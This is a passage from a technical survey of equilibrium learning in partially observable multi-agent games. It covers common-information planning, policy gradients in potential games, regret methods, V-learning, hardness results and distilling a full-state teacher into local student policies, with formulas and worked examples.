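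In return, the agents must share a random seed when they act, and the guarantee covers only the deviations in Liu and Zhang's definition, in which an agent departs from its current recommendation based on what it knows at that step. Because no agent learns its later recommendations in advance, the algorithm can work backward from the last stage, using the average value of later stages. This approach fails for normal-form equilibria in the stop-or-enter game.

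The theorem also does not specify which equilibrium the algorithm will find. A game like Chicken has correlated equilibria with very different payoffs, and regret learning stops at whichever one it reaches.

Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi independently obtained a similar result in 2023. Their algorithm, as Liu and Zhang describe it, finds coarse correlated equilibria when all agents make the same observations and see one another's actions. It plans with a known model rather than learning one. Because full sharing leaves no private information, a prescription is just a distribution over actions.

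### Why the best team policy is harder to find

When all agents share the same reward, we usually want the policy that earns the most, not just any equilibrium. In the robots' table, always going left is an equilibrium that earns 0.50, but following the cameras earns 0.64. Both robots have to switch at once to reach the better outcome, because if only one starts following its camera, the reward drops to 0.40.

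Liu and Zhang prove that finding the best team policy is NP-hard even for two agents with one-step delayed sharing and $\gamma = 1$. They start from a problem that Tsitsiklis and Athans studied in 1985. Two people each receive a number, drawn from a known joint distribution, and each chooses an action using only their own number. The task is to find the pair of decision rules with the lowest expected cost. Liu and Zhang turn this into a one-step game whose state is the pair of numbers. The joint observation reveals the state completely, but the game ends before any delayed information arrives.

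The difficult step in the common-information method is maximising over all agents' prescriptions together. The expected reward is linear in each prescription when the others are fixed, so it is easy to improve one agent at a time, but this process can stop at an outcome like "always left, always left". Stopping there is acceptable if the goal is to find an equilibrium, but not if it is to find the best policy.

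Some structures make the joint maximisation easy. If only one agent at a time affects the state and each agent's action makes a separate contribution to the reward, the agents can optimise separately. If each agent's private information includes that of the agent before it, a better-informed agent can predict exactly what the less informed ones will do, and the algorithm can solve for the agents one after another. All the sharing patterns above except the one-step delay have one of these two structures, provided that the reward in the last two patterns splits into separate contributions. The maximisation is also easy under the one-step delay if each agent has its own part of the state, which only it affects and observes, and its own part of the reward. The planning time is then quasi-polynomial, as it is for equilibria.

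### Policy gradients with shared information

Liu and Zhang's algorithm builds a model and solves many small games. Most researchers instead adjust policies by following a gradient. *Internal State-Based Policy Gradient Methods for Partially Observable Markov Potential Games* (Yang and Doan, 2026) proves a guarantee for a gradient method, but only for Nash equilibria.

Their guarantee applies to potential games. In such a game there is a single function $\Phi$ of the joint policy, called the potential, and whenever one agent changes its policy, its own expected reward changes by exactly as much as $\Phi$:

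$$V_i^{\pi_i' \times \pi_{-i}} - V_i^{\pi} = \Phi(\pi_i' \times \pi_{-i}) - \Phi(\pi).$$

Here $V_i$ is agent $i$'s discounted long-run reward. If all agents have the same reward, that reward is the potential. Agents in a potential game can also have conflicting interests, as in Chicken. Its potential is 0 if both drivers swerve, 1 if exactly one does, and −1 if they crash. A driver who switches from swerving to daring gains 1 if the other swerves and loses 2 if the other dares, which equals the change in potential in each case.

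In the method of Yang and Doan, agents share part of their observations and actions, and each compresses what it knows into a finite memory. One part of the memory summarises the shared information and is the same for all agents, while another summarises the agent's own history. Examples are the last few observations or the output of a recurrent network. Let $\hat h_i$ stand for agent $i$'s memory together with its current observation. All agents update their policies simultaneously by

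$$\pi_i^{t+1}(u_i \mid \hat h_i) \propto \pi_i^t(u_i \mid \hat h_i)\, \exp\!\left( \frac{\eta\, A_i^t(\hat h_i, u_i)}{1-\beta} \right),$$

where $\eta$ is the step size, $\beta$ the discount factor, and the advantage $A_i^t$ is how much more the agent expects from action $u_i$ than from its current policy. Actions with positive advantages become more likely.

After $T$ updates, the Nash gap averaged over all the policies so far is at most

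$$O\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{n}{aT}}\right) + \frac{2\sqrt{2}\,\phi_{\max}}{1-\beta} \sqrt{d_b^2 + \frac{3Mn}{a(1-\beta)}\, d_b}.$$

The first term falls towards zero as training continues. The second does not depend on $T$, so it remains however long training runs. It comes from compressing the shared information, and $d_b$ measures how far the belief based on the compressed information can be from the belief based on all of it. The largest potential at a single step is $\phi_{\max}$, the smallest probability that a policy gives to the best actions is $a$, and the smallest frequency of any $\hat h_i$ is $1/M$.

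The floor can exceed the largest possible gap. Suppose there are two agents, the potential at each step lies between 0 and 1, $\beta = 0.9$, $a = 0.5$ and $M = 10$. No gap in this game can exceed 10, but if $d_b = 0.01$, the floor is about 98. For small $d_b$, the floor falls only with the square root of $d_b$, so making the memory a hundred times more accurate lowers the floor by a factor of ten. Lowering it to 1 would require $d_b$ to be about $10^{-6}$.

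The theorem also assumes that the agents know their advantages exactly, whereas in practice they have to estimate them from data. It bounds the average gap over training, so the final policy's gap may be larger than the bound.

Yang and Doan tested a neural version of the method in three games with a shared reward. In both games where they tested the effect of memory, policies that remembered the last two steps earned more than policies that saw only the current observation. In one of these games, where two nodes share a channel that carries one message at a time, the policies without memory failed to learn. They did not measure Nash gaps, and a rising reward curve does not show that the gap falls at the predicted rate.

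The agents use no shared seed, so the method targets product policies and cannot achieve the added benefits of a correlated equilibrium, such as the higher average payoff that a mediator makes possible in Chicken.

In some games, the potential allows agents to learn without sharing any of their history. Jordan and Kamgarpour study potential games in which each agent has its own part of the state, which only it can affect and observe, and the agents influence one another only through their rewards. If the effect of the agents' initial beliefs fades quickly enough, and exploration visits the relevant histories often enough, agents that never communicate can learn an approximate Nash equilibrium in quasi-polynomial time. This bound does not grow exponentially with the number of agents, whereas Liu and Zhang's does.

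## Learning guarantees for agents that share no history

If agents cannot exchange observations while they act, they have no common information to plan with, and Liu and Zhang's method does not apply. Other methods can still provably learn an equilibrium, but their proofs rely on other assumptions, such as unlimited computing power, a short game or a state that everyone can see. Most of these methods produce a correlated policy, which the agents can carry out only with a shared random seed.

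### Weakly revealing games

Liu and colleagues study games in which agents act on their local histories alone, but a central learner sees everyone's observations and actions after each episode. The joint observations have to carry some information about the hidden state. A game is $\alpha$-weakly revealing if, at every step $h$,

$$\big\| \mathbb{O}_h^{\top} v \big\|_2 \ge \alpha\, \| v \|_2$$

for every vector $v$ with one entry per state, where $\|\cdot\|_2$ is the ordinary Euclidean length. In matrix terms, the smallest of the $S$ singular values of $\mathbb{O}_h$ is at least $\alpha$. As with $\gamma$-observability, two different beliefs about the state can then never predict the same observations. The two-state sensor that is right three times out of four has $\alpha = 0.5$. When there are fewer joint observations than states, the condition always fails for a single step, but a version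 that uses $m$ consecutive steps may hold. The amount of data required then grows with $A^m$.

The algorithm keeps a set of plausible models of the game. A model $\theta$ specifies how states follow one another and which observations they produce. After each episode, the algorithm keeps the models that explain all the recorded episodes $\tau^1, \dots, \tau^k$ almost as well as the best one does:

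$$\sum_{j} \log \mathbb{P}_\theta(\tau^j) \ge \max_{\theta'} \sum_{j} \log \mathbb{P}_{\theta'}(\tau^j) - \Delta.$$

The margin $\Delta$ is large enough to keep the true model in the set with high probability. For every deterministic joint policy and every agent, the algorithm then computes the highest value that any model in the set allows. These optimistic values are the payoffs of a one-shot game whose actions are whole policies. The algorithm finds an equilibrium $\pi$ of this game, plays it for one episode and updates the set of models. The equilibrium can be Nash, correlated or coarse correlated, depending on the goal.

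Optimism spares the algorithm from having to test every deviation. Let $\bar V_i$ be agent $i$'s optimistic value, and let $\pi^{\phi}$ be the joint policy after agent $i$ applies the modification $\phi$. Then

$$V_i^{\pi^{\phi}} \le \bar V_i^{\pi^{\phi}} \le \bar V_i^{\pi}.$$

The left inequality holds because the true model is one of the plausible ones, and the right one holds because $\pi$ is an equilibrium of the optimistic game. The agent's gain from deviating is therefore at most $\bar V_i^{\pi} - V_i^{\pi}$, the amount by which the algorithm overestimated the value of the policy it just played. Playing that policy also produces the data that will correct the overestimate.

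Liu and colleagues prove that after a number of episodes polynomial in $S$, $A$, $O$, $H$ and $1/\alpha$, divided by $\epsilon^2$, a policy picked at random from those the algorithm played is an $\epsilon$-approximate equilibrium with probability at least 1/2. This is far less data than the quasi-polynomial bound for agents that share part of their history. But $A$ and $O$ are the numbers of joint actions and joint observations, and the margin $\Delta$ grows with $S^2A + SO$, roughly the number of unknown probabilities in the model. With ten states, and two actions and two observations per agent, that sum is 440 for two agents, 112,640 for ten and about 115 million for twenty.

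Computation is a bigger obstacle than data. If two agents each have 42 local histories, there are $2^{84}$ deterministic joint policies, about $2 \times 10^{25}$, and the algorithm has to search the set of models for each one. The theorem shows that a modest amount of data contains enough information to find an equilibrium, but it doesn't give a practical way to compute one.

The learner also depends on seeing everyone's observations. Liu and colleagues show this in a setting where the learner controls one player and tries to earn as much as it could guarantee against the worst possible opponents. If it sees only its own observations and actions, its total shortfall can grow in proportion to the number of episodes until that number is exponential in the size of the game. This happens even in a two-player zero-sum game with $\alpha = 1$, against an opponent whose fixed policy the learner knows.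 If the players can watch a replay from everyone's perspective after each game, which is a form of privileged information, the shortfall after $k$ episodes grows only with $\sqrt{k}$.

### Regret in tree-shaped games

Agents can learn from their own observations alone if they have few enough local histories. *Sample-Efficient Learning of Correlated Equilibria in Extensive-Form Games* (Song, Mei and Bai, 2022) assumes that the game is a tree, so only one sequence of earlier states and joint actions leads to each state. It also assumes perfect recall, meaning that agents remember all their past observations and actions. Any POSG with a fixed number of steps fits this description if we treat each complete history as a state, but the tree can be enormous.

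The target is an extensive-form correlated equilibrium, in which agents receive their recommendations one step at a time. Celli, Farina and colleagues found the first method by which agents can reach one through separate regret minimisation. As Song and colleagues describe it, the method minimises trigger regret. Recall that a trigger is a local history $\tau_i$ together with a recommended action $a_i$. Suppose the agents have played the product policies $\pi^1, \dots, \pi^T$. Agent $i$'s regret for the trigger is

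$$R_i^T(\tau_i, a_i) = \max_{\pi_i'} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \Big[ V_i^{t}\big(\tau_i, a_i \to \pi_i'\big) - V_i^{\pi^t} \Big],$$

where $V_i^t(\tau_i, a_i \to \pi_i')$ is what the agent would have earned in round $t$ by obeying until the trigger occurred and following $\pi_i'$ from then on. If we divide by $T$, the right side becomes the gain from this deviation when a mediator draws one of the $T$ joint policies at random. If every trigger's average regret is at most $\epsilon$, no single trigger deviation from that mixture gains more than $\epsilon$.

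An agent with many triggers can minimise these regrets by running a separate learner at each local history. The learner at $\tau_i$ weights its rewards by the probability that chance and the other agents would lead to $\tau_i$ if agent $i$ always took the actions that lead there. This weight excludes the agent's own probability of reaching $\tau_i$, so a local history that the current policy avoids still gets a meaningful estimate. Perfect recall makes this possible because the probability of reaching a state then factors into one term for chance and one for each agent.

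Song and colleagues also consider agents who keep hearing recommendations until they have deviated $K$ times. The case $K = 1$ is the usual extensive-form equilibrium, and a larger $K$ makes the equilibrium condition stricter. For example, the theft scheme before the game of Chicken is an equilibrium for $K = 1$ because the thief gains 0.3 but loses advice worth 1/3. With $K = 2$, the thief keeps the 0.3 and still hears the advice for Chicken, so the scheme is no longer an equilibrium.

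If the agents can compute the exact consequences of every action, the method needs about $X A^{K} / \epsilon^2$ rounds, where $X$ is the largest number of local histories that any agent has, $A$ is now the largest number of actions of a single agent, and $K$ is at most $H$. If each agent sees only its own observations, actions and rewards, the number of episodes is about

$$\frac{X A^{K+1}}{\epsilon^2}.$$

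This was the first such guarantee for agents who learn an extensive-form correlated equilibrium only from play, and no method can improve on the linear dependence on $X$. In the example from the first section, with 42 local histories, two actions and $\epsilon = 0.1$, the formula gives 16,800 episodes for $K = 1$ if we set the omitted factors to 1. The bound does not multiply the sizes of the agents' action sets together, so adding agents does not cause the exponential growth of the previous method.

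The number of episodes in the guarantee grows quickly with the length of the game. With two observations and two actions, an agent has about 700,000 local histories in a ten-step game and $7 \times 10^{11}$ in a twenty-step game, for which the formula gives $3 \times 10^{14}$ episodes. The guarantee is polynomial in the number of local histories, but that number is exponential in the length of the game, so the result is compatible with the exponential lower bound of Liu and colleagues for players who see only their own observations.

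### Why the last policy is not the equilibrium

As in Hart and Mas-Colell's procedure, the equilibrium is the whole record of play, and the final policy may be far from it. *Learning Efficient Correlated Equilibria* (Borowski, Marden and Shamma, 2015) includes a game that shows how far apart the two can be, where $\varepsilon$ is a small positive number.

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
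| **Top** | $1, -\varepsilon$ | $-\varepsilon, 1$ | $0, 0$ |
| **Centre** | $0, 0$ | $1, -\varepsilon$ | $-\varepsilon, 1$ |
| **Bottom** | $-\varepsilon, 1$ | $0, 0$ | $1, -\varepsilon$ |

Suppose the players start at (Top, Left), and whoever is losing switches to the best reply. The column player moves to Middle, the row player then moves to Centre, and play cycles through the six outcomes with non-zero payoffs. Over a full cycle each player averages almost 1/2, compared with about 1/3 in the only Nash equilibrium. A mediator who picks one of the six outcomes at random achieves the same average, and this mixture is a coarse correlated equilibrium. It is not quite a correlated equilibrium, because a row player who is told to play Top gains $\varepsilon/2$ by playing Centre. But wherever the cycle stops, one player can gain $1 + \varepsilon$ by switching, so the last policy on its own has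 one of the largest possible equilibrium gaps.

Averaging each player's behaviour separately does not help either, because the players would then choose independently, playing each action a third of the time, and earn only the Nash payoff.

To carry out the mixture, the agents must store all $T$ policies and draw the same index $t$ at the start of each episode. Twenty random bits are enough to choose among a million policies, but storing the policies is a greater burden if each one is a neural network.

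Song and colleagues prove their guarantee for a mediator who keeps the index $t$ secret and reveals one action at a time. An agent that knows $t$ also knows its whole recommended policy, which can break the equilibrium, as in the stop-or-enter game. If it also knows the other agents' stored policies, it can play the best response to them. Agents on the same team have no reason to do this, but self-interested agents do, so they need a mediator they cannot inspect.

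### Learning with a common signal

Agents that will need a shared signal to act could also use it while they learn. Borowski and colleagues let all agents see a random number $z$ between 0 and 1 in every round of a repeated one-shot game. Each agent chooses a signal-based strategy, which divides this interval into at most $\Omega$ equal parts and assigns an action to each. In Chicken, for example, four parts are enough for the scheme that gives each driver 5.25. Both drivers swerve on two of the parts, and each driver dares alone on one of the other two.

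Agents see only the signal, their own actions and their own payoffs. The algorithm labels each agent as content or discontent. A content agent almost always keeps its current strategy, but occasionally it tries a constant action and adopts it if its average payoff rises by more than a small threshold. If its payoff falls because other agents have changed their behavior, it becomes discontent and tries random signal-based strategies. It settles on one with probability $\varepsilon^{1-u}$, where $u$ is the average payoff, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and $\varepsilon$ is now the rate of experimentation. At $\varepsilon = 0.01$, this probability is about 0.4 for a payoff of 0.8 and 0.1 for a payoff of 0.5. Agents therefore tend to settle on strategies that give everyone high payoffs.

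Borowski and colleagues prove that, if $\varepsilon$ is small enough, the agents eventually spend almost all their time playing the coarse correlated equilibrium with the highest total payoff among those their strategies can express. Their play at the time is itself the equilibrium, so there is no need to average over the past. If their strategies cannot express any equilibrium, the agents instead maximise their total payoff, even though some could gain by deviating.

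The equilibrium holds only against deviations that ignore the signal. In Chicken, both drivers see $z$, so either could gain by daring whenever the scheme assigns both to swerve. A content agent never finds this deviation because it tries only constant actions, but a more flexible learner could find it and break the equilibrium.

The algorithm is also extremely slow, because the theorem requires each phase of evaluation to last $1/\varepsilon^{nc+1}$ rounds, where $c$ is greater than the number of agents $n$. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, that is more than $10^{10}$ rounds for two agents and more than $10^{20}$ for three. In a simulated two-player game, Borowski and colleagues used shorter phases than the proof requires. Play was in the best equilibrium 9 per cent of the time at $\varepsilon = 0.15$ and 87 per cent at $\varepsilon = 0.01$.

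### Learning with private signals

An appendix to *Learning in Multi-Player Stochastic Games* (Brown, 2022) adds a hidden state to the games in the previous subsection. In each round the environment draws a state, and each agent observes a private signal about it, chooses an action and receives a reward. The agents' signals may be correlated in any way. Each agent runs one swap-regret learner for each signal it might see, and after every round it updates the learner for the signal it saw.

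Brown proves that the sequence of policies approaches a Bayes correlated equilibrium. The number of rounds grows roughly with

$$\frac{M^2 N^3 \log N}{\epsilon^2},$$

where $M$ is the largest number of signals that an agent can receive and $N$ is the number of actions. The number of states does not matter, because the agents never try to identify the state. The factor $M^2$ arises because the regrets for different signals add up, so each learner has to bring its own regret down to a fraction $1/M$ of the total.

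The algorithm in Brown's result reaches only a special case of the equilibrium. Its mixture of past policies does not depend on the state, so a mediator without any information could produce it. In the hidden-bit game, agents that learned this way would still earn at most 1/2.

The proof also assumes that the environment draws a new state every round, regardless of the agents' earlier actions. A signal therefore always implies the same thing about the state, whereas in a multi-step POSG its implications can change with the agents' policies. Brown's results for multi-step games assume that every agent sees the state.

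### V-learning

When the state is visible, agents can learn a correlated equilibrium separately and so avoid the exponential growth in joint actions as agents are added. *V-Learning* (Jin, Liu and Wang, 2021) does this by giving each agent a table with one estimated value per state and step. Many other methods estimate a value for every joint action in every state, which means 1,024 values per state for ten agents with two actions each. An agent using V-learning does not need to be told that other agents exist.

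Each agent runs a bandit algorithm at every state and step. This is a regret-minimising method that learns only from the reward of the action taken. The reward given to the algorithm is the immediate reward plus the estimated value of the next state. The agent then updates its estimate of the current state's value from the rewards it has received there. If all agents do this, the number of episodes needed depends on the largest action set of any single agent. The method finds correlated and coarse correlated equilibria in general, and Nash equilibria in two-player zero-sum games.

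Its output is again a mixture of past policies, but the agents have to draw from the past repeatedly during an episode. *Õ(T^{-1}) Convergence to (Coarse) Correlated Equilibria in Full-Information General-Sum Markov Games* (Mao, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) describes such a procedure for a related method. At the first step, the agents use their shared seed to draw one of the training rounds, and they play their policies from that round. At each later step they draw again, but only from rounds up to the one they drew before. They must redraw because the agents in each round learned from value estimates that came from earlier rounds, and what follows an action in play has to match the future they expected when they learned it.

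Mao and colleagues also show that learning can be faster if an agent can look up the expected reward of every action it might have taken in every state. The equilibrium gap after $T$ rounds is then about $1/T$ instead of the usual $1/\sqrt{T}$. Ignoring constants, reaching a gap of 0.001 takes a thousand rounds instead of a million.

A more recent variant concerns games such as markets and communication networks, in which an agent's reward depends on the others only through a total or average. *Decentralized MARL for Coarse Correlated Equilibrium in Aggregative Markov Games* (Huang, Mu and Chen, 2026) divides learning at each state into stages. Agents keep their value estimates fixed during a stage and set the length of the next one according to how much the total has been fluctuating. The method reaches an $\epsilon$-approximate coarse correlated equilibrium in about $S A_{\max} H^5 / \epsilon^2$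 episodes, where $A_{\max}$ is the size of the largest individual action set. With ten states, two actions, ten steps and $\epsilon = 0.1$, this is $2 \times 10^8$ episodes. Despite the games' special structure, the bound does not yet improve on existing ones for general games. The algorithm also needs the total as an input, so agents must be able to observe it or work it out.

### What happens to V-learning when the state is hidden

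The methods so far differ most in what the agents observe.

| Method | State | What learning uses | What the agents need when they act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Hidden | All agents' observations and actions | A shared seed, unless the target is Nash |
| Song and colleagues | Hidden | Each agent's own observations, actions and rewards | A mediator who draws from past policies |
| Borowski and colleagues | None | Own actions and payoffs, and the common signal | The common signal |
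| Brown, private signals | Hidden, drawn afresh each round | Own signals, actions and rewards | A shared draw from past policies |
| Jin and colleagues | Visible | The state, own actions and rewards | The state and a shared seed |
| Mao and colleagues | Visible | The state and the expected reward of every own action | The state and a shared seed |
| Huang and colleagues | Visible | The state, own actions and rewards, and the total | The state and a shared seed |

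V-learning's guarantee fails for two reasons when each agent uses its local history in place of the state.

One obstacle, which also blocks backward induction, is that what an agent can infer from its local history depends on the agents' earlier policies. V-learning needs values at late steps to settle first, so that earlier steps can build on them. But if one agent secretly sets a switch and another later has to guess its position, the value of guessing "up" depends on how often the first agent currently chooses up, which is still changing.

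The other reason is that using the output means drawing from the record of past play at the current state, so all agents must know which state's record to use. Agents with different local histories have no common entry to look up, so they cannot use a shared seed to match their draws.

Song and colleagues' method avoids both problems. Its regret bounds hold no matter how the other agents' policies change, and the mediator draws one complete joint policy per episode, so the agents need no common state. However, the method requires a learner for every local history.

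### The hardness of learning independently

V-learning uses shared randomness only after training. It would be simpler if the policies the agents played during training, mixed with equal weights, already formed an equilibrium. Foster, Golowich and Kakade (2023) proved in *Hardness of Independent Learning and Sparse Equilibrium Computation in Markov Games* that no efficient method can guarantee this, even when every agent sees the state.

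Unless PPAD-hard problems have fast algorithms, no polynomial-time algorithm can output a sequence of product policies that keeps every agent's average regret small in all three-player games. The same holds for two-player games if the policies depend only on the current state and step. If the game is unknown, the number of episodes needed grows exponentially with the number of agents, whatever the computing power. These limits apply even to a central algorithm that controls all the agents, and the limits on computing time apply even if it knows the rules of the game.

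The proof concerns sparse equilibria, which are coarse correlated equilibria made from a small number of product policies. If the mediator draws one of 1,000 product policies for a long game, an agent that watches the others can gradually work out which one was drawn, predict their actions and respond to them. The mixture can still be an equilibrium only if, at some point, the agents play close to a Nash equilibrium of the game they face. A fast method for finding sparse equilibria would therefore also find Nash equilibria quickly.

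V-learning avoids this problem because its output is not sparse. The agents redraw from the stored rounds at every step, so with 1,000 rounds and ten steps there can be up to $10^{30}$ combinations. The shared seed therefore lets agents learn with exponentially fewer episodes as the number of agents grows, in addition to letting them play an equilibrium they have already found.

A game with a visible state is a special case of a POSG, so this obstacle also applies to the general class of POSGs. The result is consistent with the regret guarantees for tree-shaped games, because those guarantees are polynomial in the number of local histories, which can be exponential in the size of the games Foster and colleagues consider.

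Agents face a further limit if they cannot assume that the others use the same method. Brown shows that keeping regret low against arbitrary opponents is NP-hard when episodes last at least three steps, even if the state is visible. The proof encodes a logic puzzle in which the task is to assign true or false to variables so that every clause holds. A clause holds if at least one of its three variables has the value the clause specifies for it. Each state stands for a variable and each action for a value. An episode visits the three variables of one clause and gives a reward of 1 if the agent's choices make the clause true. A policy that does well in every episode therefore solves the puzzle.

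### Nash equilibria without a seed or communication

Agents can play a Nash equilibrium without a mediator, seed or stored record. In some games with hidden state, they can also find one without central help in training. Jordan and Kamgarpour prove this for potential games in which each agent has its own part of the state. Each agent sees only its own observations, actions and rewards, and the agents agree beforehand to run the same algorithm.

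The separate states avoid the problem that makes V-learning fail. Agent $i$'s part of the state changes only in response to its own actions, and its observations depend only on that part. The distribution over its own state given its local history therefore doesn't depend on the other agents' policies. The others still affect its reward, but only through averages that the agent can estimate from experience.

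Because local histories keep growing, each agent remembers only its last $m$ observations and actions. This works if old information loses its relevance. Jordan and Kamgarpour assume that whenever two different beliefs about the state receive the same new action and observation, the distance between them shrinks by at least a factor of $1 - \rho$. The environment has to be random enough, and the observations noisy enough, for this to hold. Liu and colleagues, by contrast, need observations that are informative. An equilibrium of the game with limited memory is then an approximate equilibrium of the real game, where agents may deviate using their full histories. The shorter memory adds at most

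$$8H^2 (1-\rho)^{m-1}$$

to the gap. In a game of 100 steps with $\rho = 0.5$, a memory of 21 steps brings this below 0.1.

In each round of training, the agents play many episodes with their current policies, mixed with some random actions. Each agent then estimates its best action for each remembered window and shifts its policy slightly towards that action. Small shifts matter because the agents all update at once. In Chicken, for example, two drivers who both swerve would each find that daring is better. If both switched completely, they would crash, switch back to swerving and repeat this forever.

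The proof needs two more assumptions. First, every observation must have at least some minimum probability $p_{\min}$ in every state, which agents can arrange by adding noise to what they see. Second, the policies that arise in training must visit the windows that an agent's best response would reach. The constant $\kappa$ measures how much more often the best response would reach a given window than the agent's actual policy does, and the guarantee weakens as $\kappa$ grows. Because $\kappa$ depends on the path training takes, it is hard to check in advance. Jordan and Kamgarpour list finding games with a small $\kappa$ as an open problem.

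These assumptions give the quasi-polynomial bound, but as with Liu and Zhang's guarantee, the actual numbers are far out of reach. The number of episodes per round contains the factor

$$\left( \frac{A}{p_{\min}\, \epsilon} \right)^{2m},$$

where $A$ is the largest number of actions of any one agent. With two actions, $p_{\min} = 0.25$, $\epsilon = 0.1$ and a memory of 21 steps, this factor alone is about $10^{80}$. In simulations of a shared radio channel and a cooperative navigation task, Jordan and Kamgarpour nevertheless saw the algorithm converge, and longer memories gave better approximations of the equilibrium.

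The theorem guarantees that at least one of the policies in training is an approximate Nash equilibrium but doesn't identify which one, so finding it still requires measuring how much each agent could gain by changing its own policy. Once it is found, each agent needs only its own policy and its recent observations to act. In a game like Chicken, however, the equilibrium may have one driver who always dares and another who always swerves. Jordan and Kamgarpour leave open whether independent learning can reach correlated equilibria in a broader class of games with hidden state.

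## Distilling a policy trained on the full state: theorems and failures

Agents that learn only from their local histories need enormous numbers of episodes, at least in the proofs. A simulator that stores the full state offers a shortcut, because one central policy can see that state and choose every agent's action. A team's task then becomes an ordinary single-agent problem with nothing hidden, which standard algorithms handle well. Each agent can then learn to imitate its part of the central policy from its local history. This is called distillation, with the central policy as the teacher and the local policies as the students. Cai, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Provable Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning with Privileged Information*, credit it with successes in walking robots and self-driving cars.

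Behaviour cloning and DAgger are two common ways to train a student to imitate a teacher. In behaviour cloning, the teacher acts and the student learns to predict its actions. In DAgger, the student acts and the teacher labels each situation with the action it would have taken, so the student also learns from situations that its own mistakes lead to. *Asymmetric Actor Critic for Image-Based Robot Learning* (2017) compared DAgger with reinforcement learning on robot tasks controlled from images. The DAgger students learned much faster at first but levelled off at a lower reward, possibly because the teacher relied on information that the images did not contain.

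### Imitation averages the teacher's actions

Let $\pi^*(a \mid s)$ be the teacher's policy and $b(s \mid \tau)$ the probability of state $s$ given the student's history $\tau$. Training usually minimises the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how badly the student's action probabilities predict the teacher's actions. For a given history,

$$\sum_s b(s \mid \tau)\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi^*(\cdot \mid s)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot \mid \tau)\big) = -\sum_a \Big[\sum_s b(s \mid \tau)\, \pi^*(a \mid s)\Big] \log \pi(a \mid \tau) + \text{constant}.$$

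The constant does not depend on the student. The rest is smallest when the student's probabilities equal the term in brackets:

$$\hat\pi(a \mid \tau) = \sum_s b(s \mid \tau)\, \pi^*(a \mid s).$$

The student that best imitates the teacher therefore plays the average of the teacher's actions over the states the student cannot tell apart. Warrington, Lavington and colleagues (2020) prove this in *Robust Asymmetric Learning in POMDPs* for any class of students that can represent the average.

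Suppose a pit lies on the left or right of a path with equal probability. Crossing safely earns 1, falling in earns 0, and a detour that avoids the path earns 0.8. The teacher sees the pit and always passes it on the other side. A student that cannot see the pit goes left or right with equal probability, so it earns 0.5 on average. It never takes the detour, because the teacher never does. More data would not help, since the student already imitates the teacher as well as it can.

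With continuous actions, the average of the teacher's actions can be one the teacher would never choose. Li and colleagues describe a field of ice with pits in the middle. The teacher passes the pits on one side or the other, but a student that learns a single steering direction, with some noise around it, heads straight for them.

### Copying a joint policy into separate students

With several students, the divergence splits into one term per student, because the logarithm of a product is a sum. Student $i$ learns the average of its own part of the teacher's joint action:

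$$\hat\pi_i(a_i \mid \tau_i) = \mathbb{E}\big[\pi_i^*(a_i \mid s) \,\big|\, \tau_i\big].$$

This formula does not tie one student's choice to another's. Suppose two robots carry a table around a pillar and earn a reward of 1 whenever both pass on the same side. The teacher sends both left in one hidden state and both right in another, and the two states are equally likely. If the robots observe nothing, each student independently goes left half the time, so they match half the time. They would always match if they chose the side with a shared random seed or followed a fixed convention such as always going left.

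Giving the students a seed helps only if training compares their joint distribution of actions, averaged over the seed, with the teacher's. If training compares each student with the teacher separately, each would learn to ignore the seed, because the teacher's choice is independent of it.

Li and colleagues restate the averaging theorem for a joint teacher and a product policy. Here the average of the teacher's joint policy is "both left" half the time and "both right" half the time, which no product policy can represent. The assumption in Warrington and colleagues' theorem therefore does not hold, and the students lose the teacher's correlation as well as its information.

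When agents have conflicting interests, losing the correlation can also destroy an equilibrium. In the best symmetric correlated equilibrium of Chicken, each driver is told to dare a quarter of the time and expects 5.25. If both drivers copy these frequencies independently, they crash one time in 16 and each expects about 5.06. A driver who always dares against the other's copied policy expects 5.25. Distillation therefore raises the equilibrium gap from zero to 3/16, even though this game has no hidden state.

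Li and colleagues give an example that combines both losses. Two agents must cross by one of two passages, each of which fits two small agents or one big one. A teacher that sees both agents' sizes sends them through the shorter passage when both are small. The students can't see each other's size, so if they copy this teacher, they jam the passage when one of them is big. Without that information, their best policy is to use separate passages every time.

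### Why a teacher that knows everything never investigates

Warrington and colleagues tested distillation in two small grid worlds, where the reward is −2 for each move, 20 for reaching the goal and −100 for hitting a hazard. In Frozen Lake, the student does not observe the location of a patch of weak ice and should walk around the lake. In Tiger Door, the student can take a short detour to press a button that shows where the goal is. The teacher observes the goal's location from the start, so it never presses the button.

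| Task | Teacher, with the full state | Distilled student | Best policy without the full state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen Lake | 10.66 | −26.6 | 4 |
| Tiger Door | 6 | −54 | 2 |

The students converged almost immediately, but to these poor policies. Reinforcement learning without distillation also failed to find a good policy within the training budget, which helps explain why distillation remains attractive.

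DAgger can produce an even worse student than behaviour cloning does. In an example from *Asymmetric On-Policy Distillation Learns In-Context Exploration* (2026), the student has to search for a goal that only the teacher can see. At every step the teacher labels the move towards the actual goal, and over many episodes the student learns to pick a random goal at each step.

For instance, suppose the goal is either ten steps to the left or ten steps to the right, and the student learns which only when it reaches one end. A student that picks a direction at random each step needs 100 steps on average to reach either end, and 110 to find the goal. A student that walks straight to one end and then, if necessary, to the other finds the goal in 20 steps on average.

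### Identifiability

Warrington and colleagues call a teacher $\pi^*$ and a student $\pi$ identifiable if the divergence between them is exactly zero in the situations the student reaches:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(s,\tau) \sim \pi}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi^*(\cdot \mid s)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot \mid \tau)\big)\Big] = 0.$$

A task is identifiable if this holds for every optimal teacher and the averaged policy produced by copying it. Repeated imitation in such a task converges to an optimal policy for the student, provided the student can represent that policy and each round of training is exact.

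This is a strong condition, because a student that reproduces the teacher's actions also earns the teacher's reward. The condition can therefore hold only if a well-trained student could not earn more by seeing the hidden information. In the pit game, the teacher earns 1 and no student can earn more than 0.8, so the condition fails for every optimal teacher. In the table game, a student can earn the maximum, but the condition still fails for some optimal teachers. A student can copy an optimal teacher that always goes left, but not one that chooses based on the hidden state.

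A small divergence is not enough either. If falling into a pit carries a penalty of 1,000, a student that makes this mistake once in a hundred episodes loses 10 per episode on average.

The condition also rules out correlation when agents act without a shared seed. Such students form a product policy, so they can match the teacher exactly only if the teacher also chooses the agents' actions independently. Any correlated equilibrium they can match exactly is therefore a Nash equilibrium.

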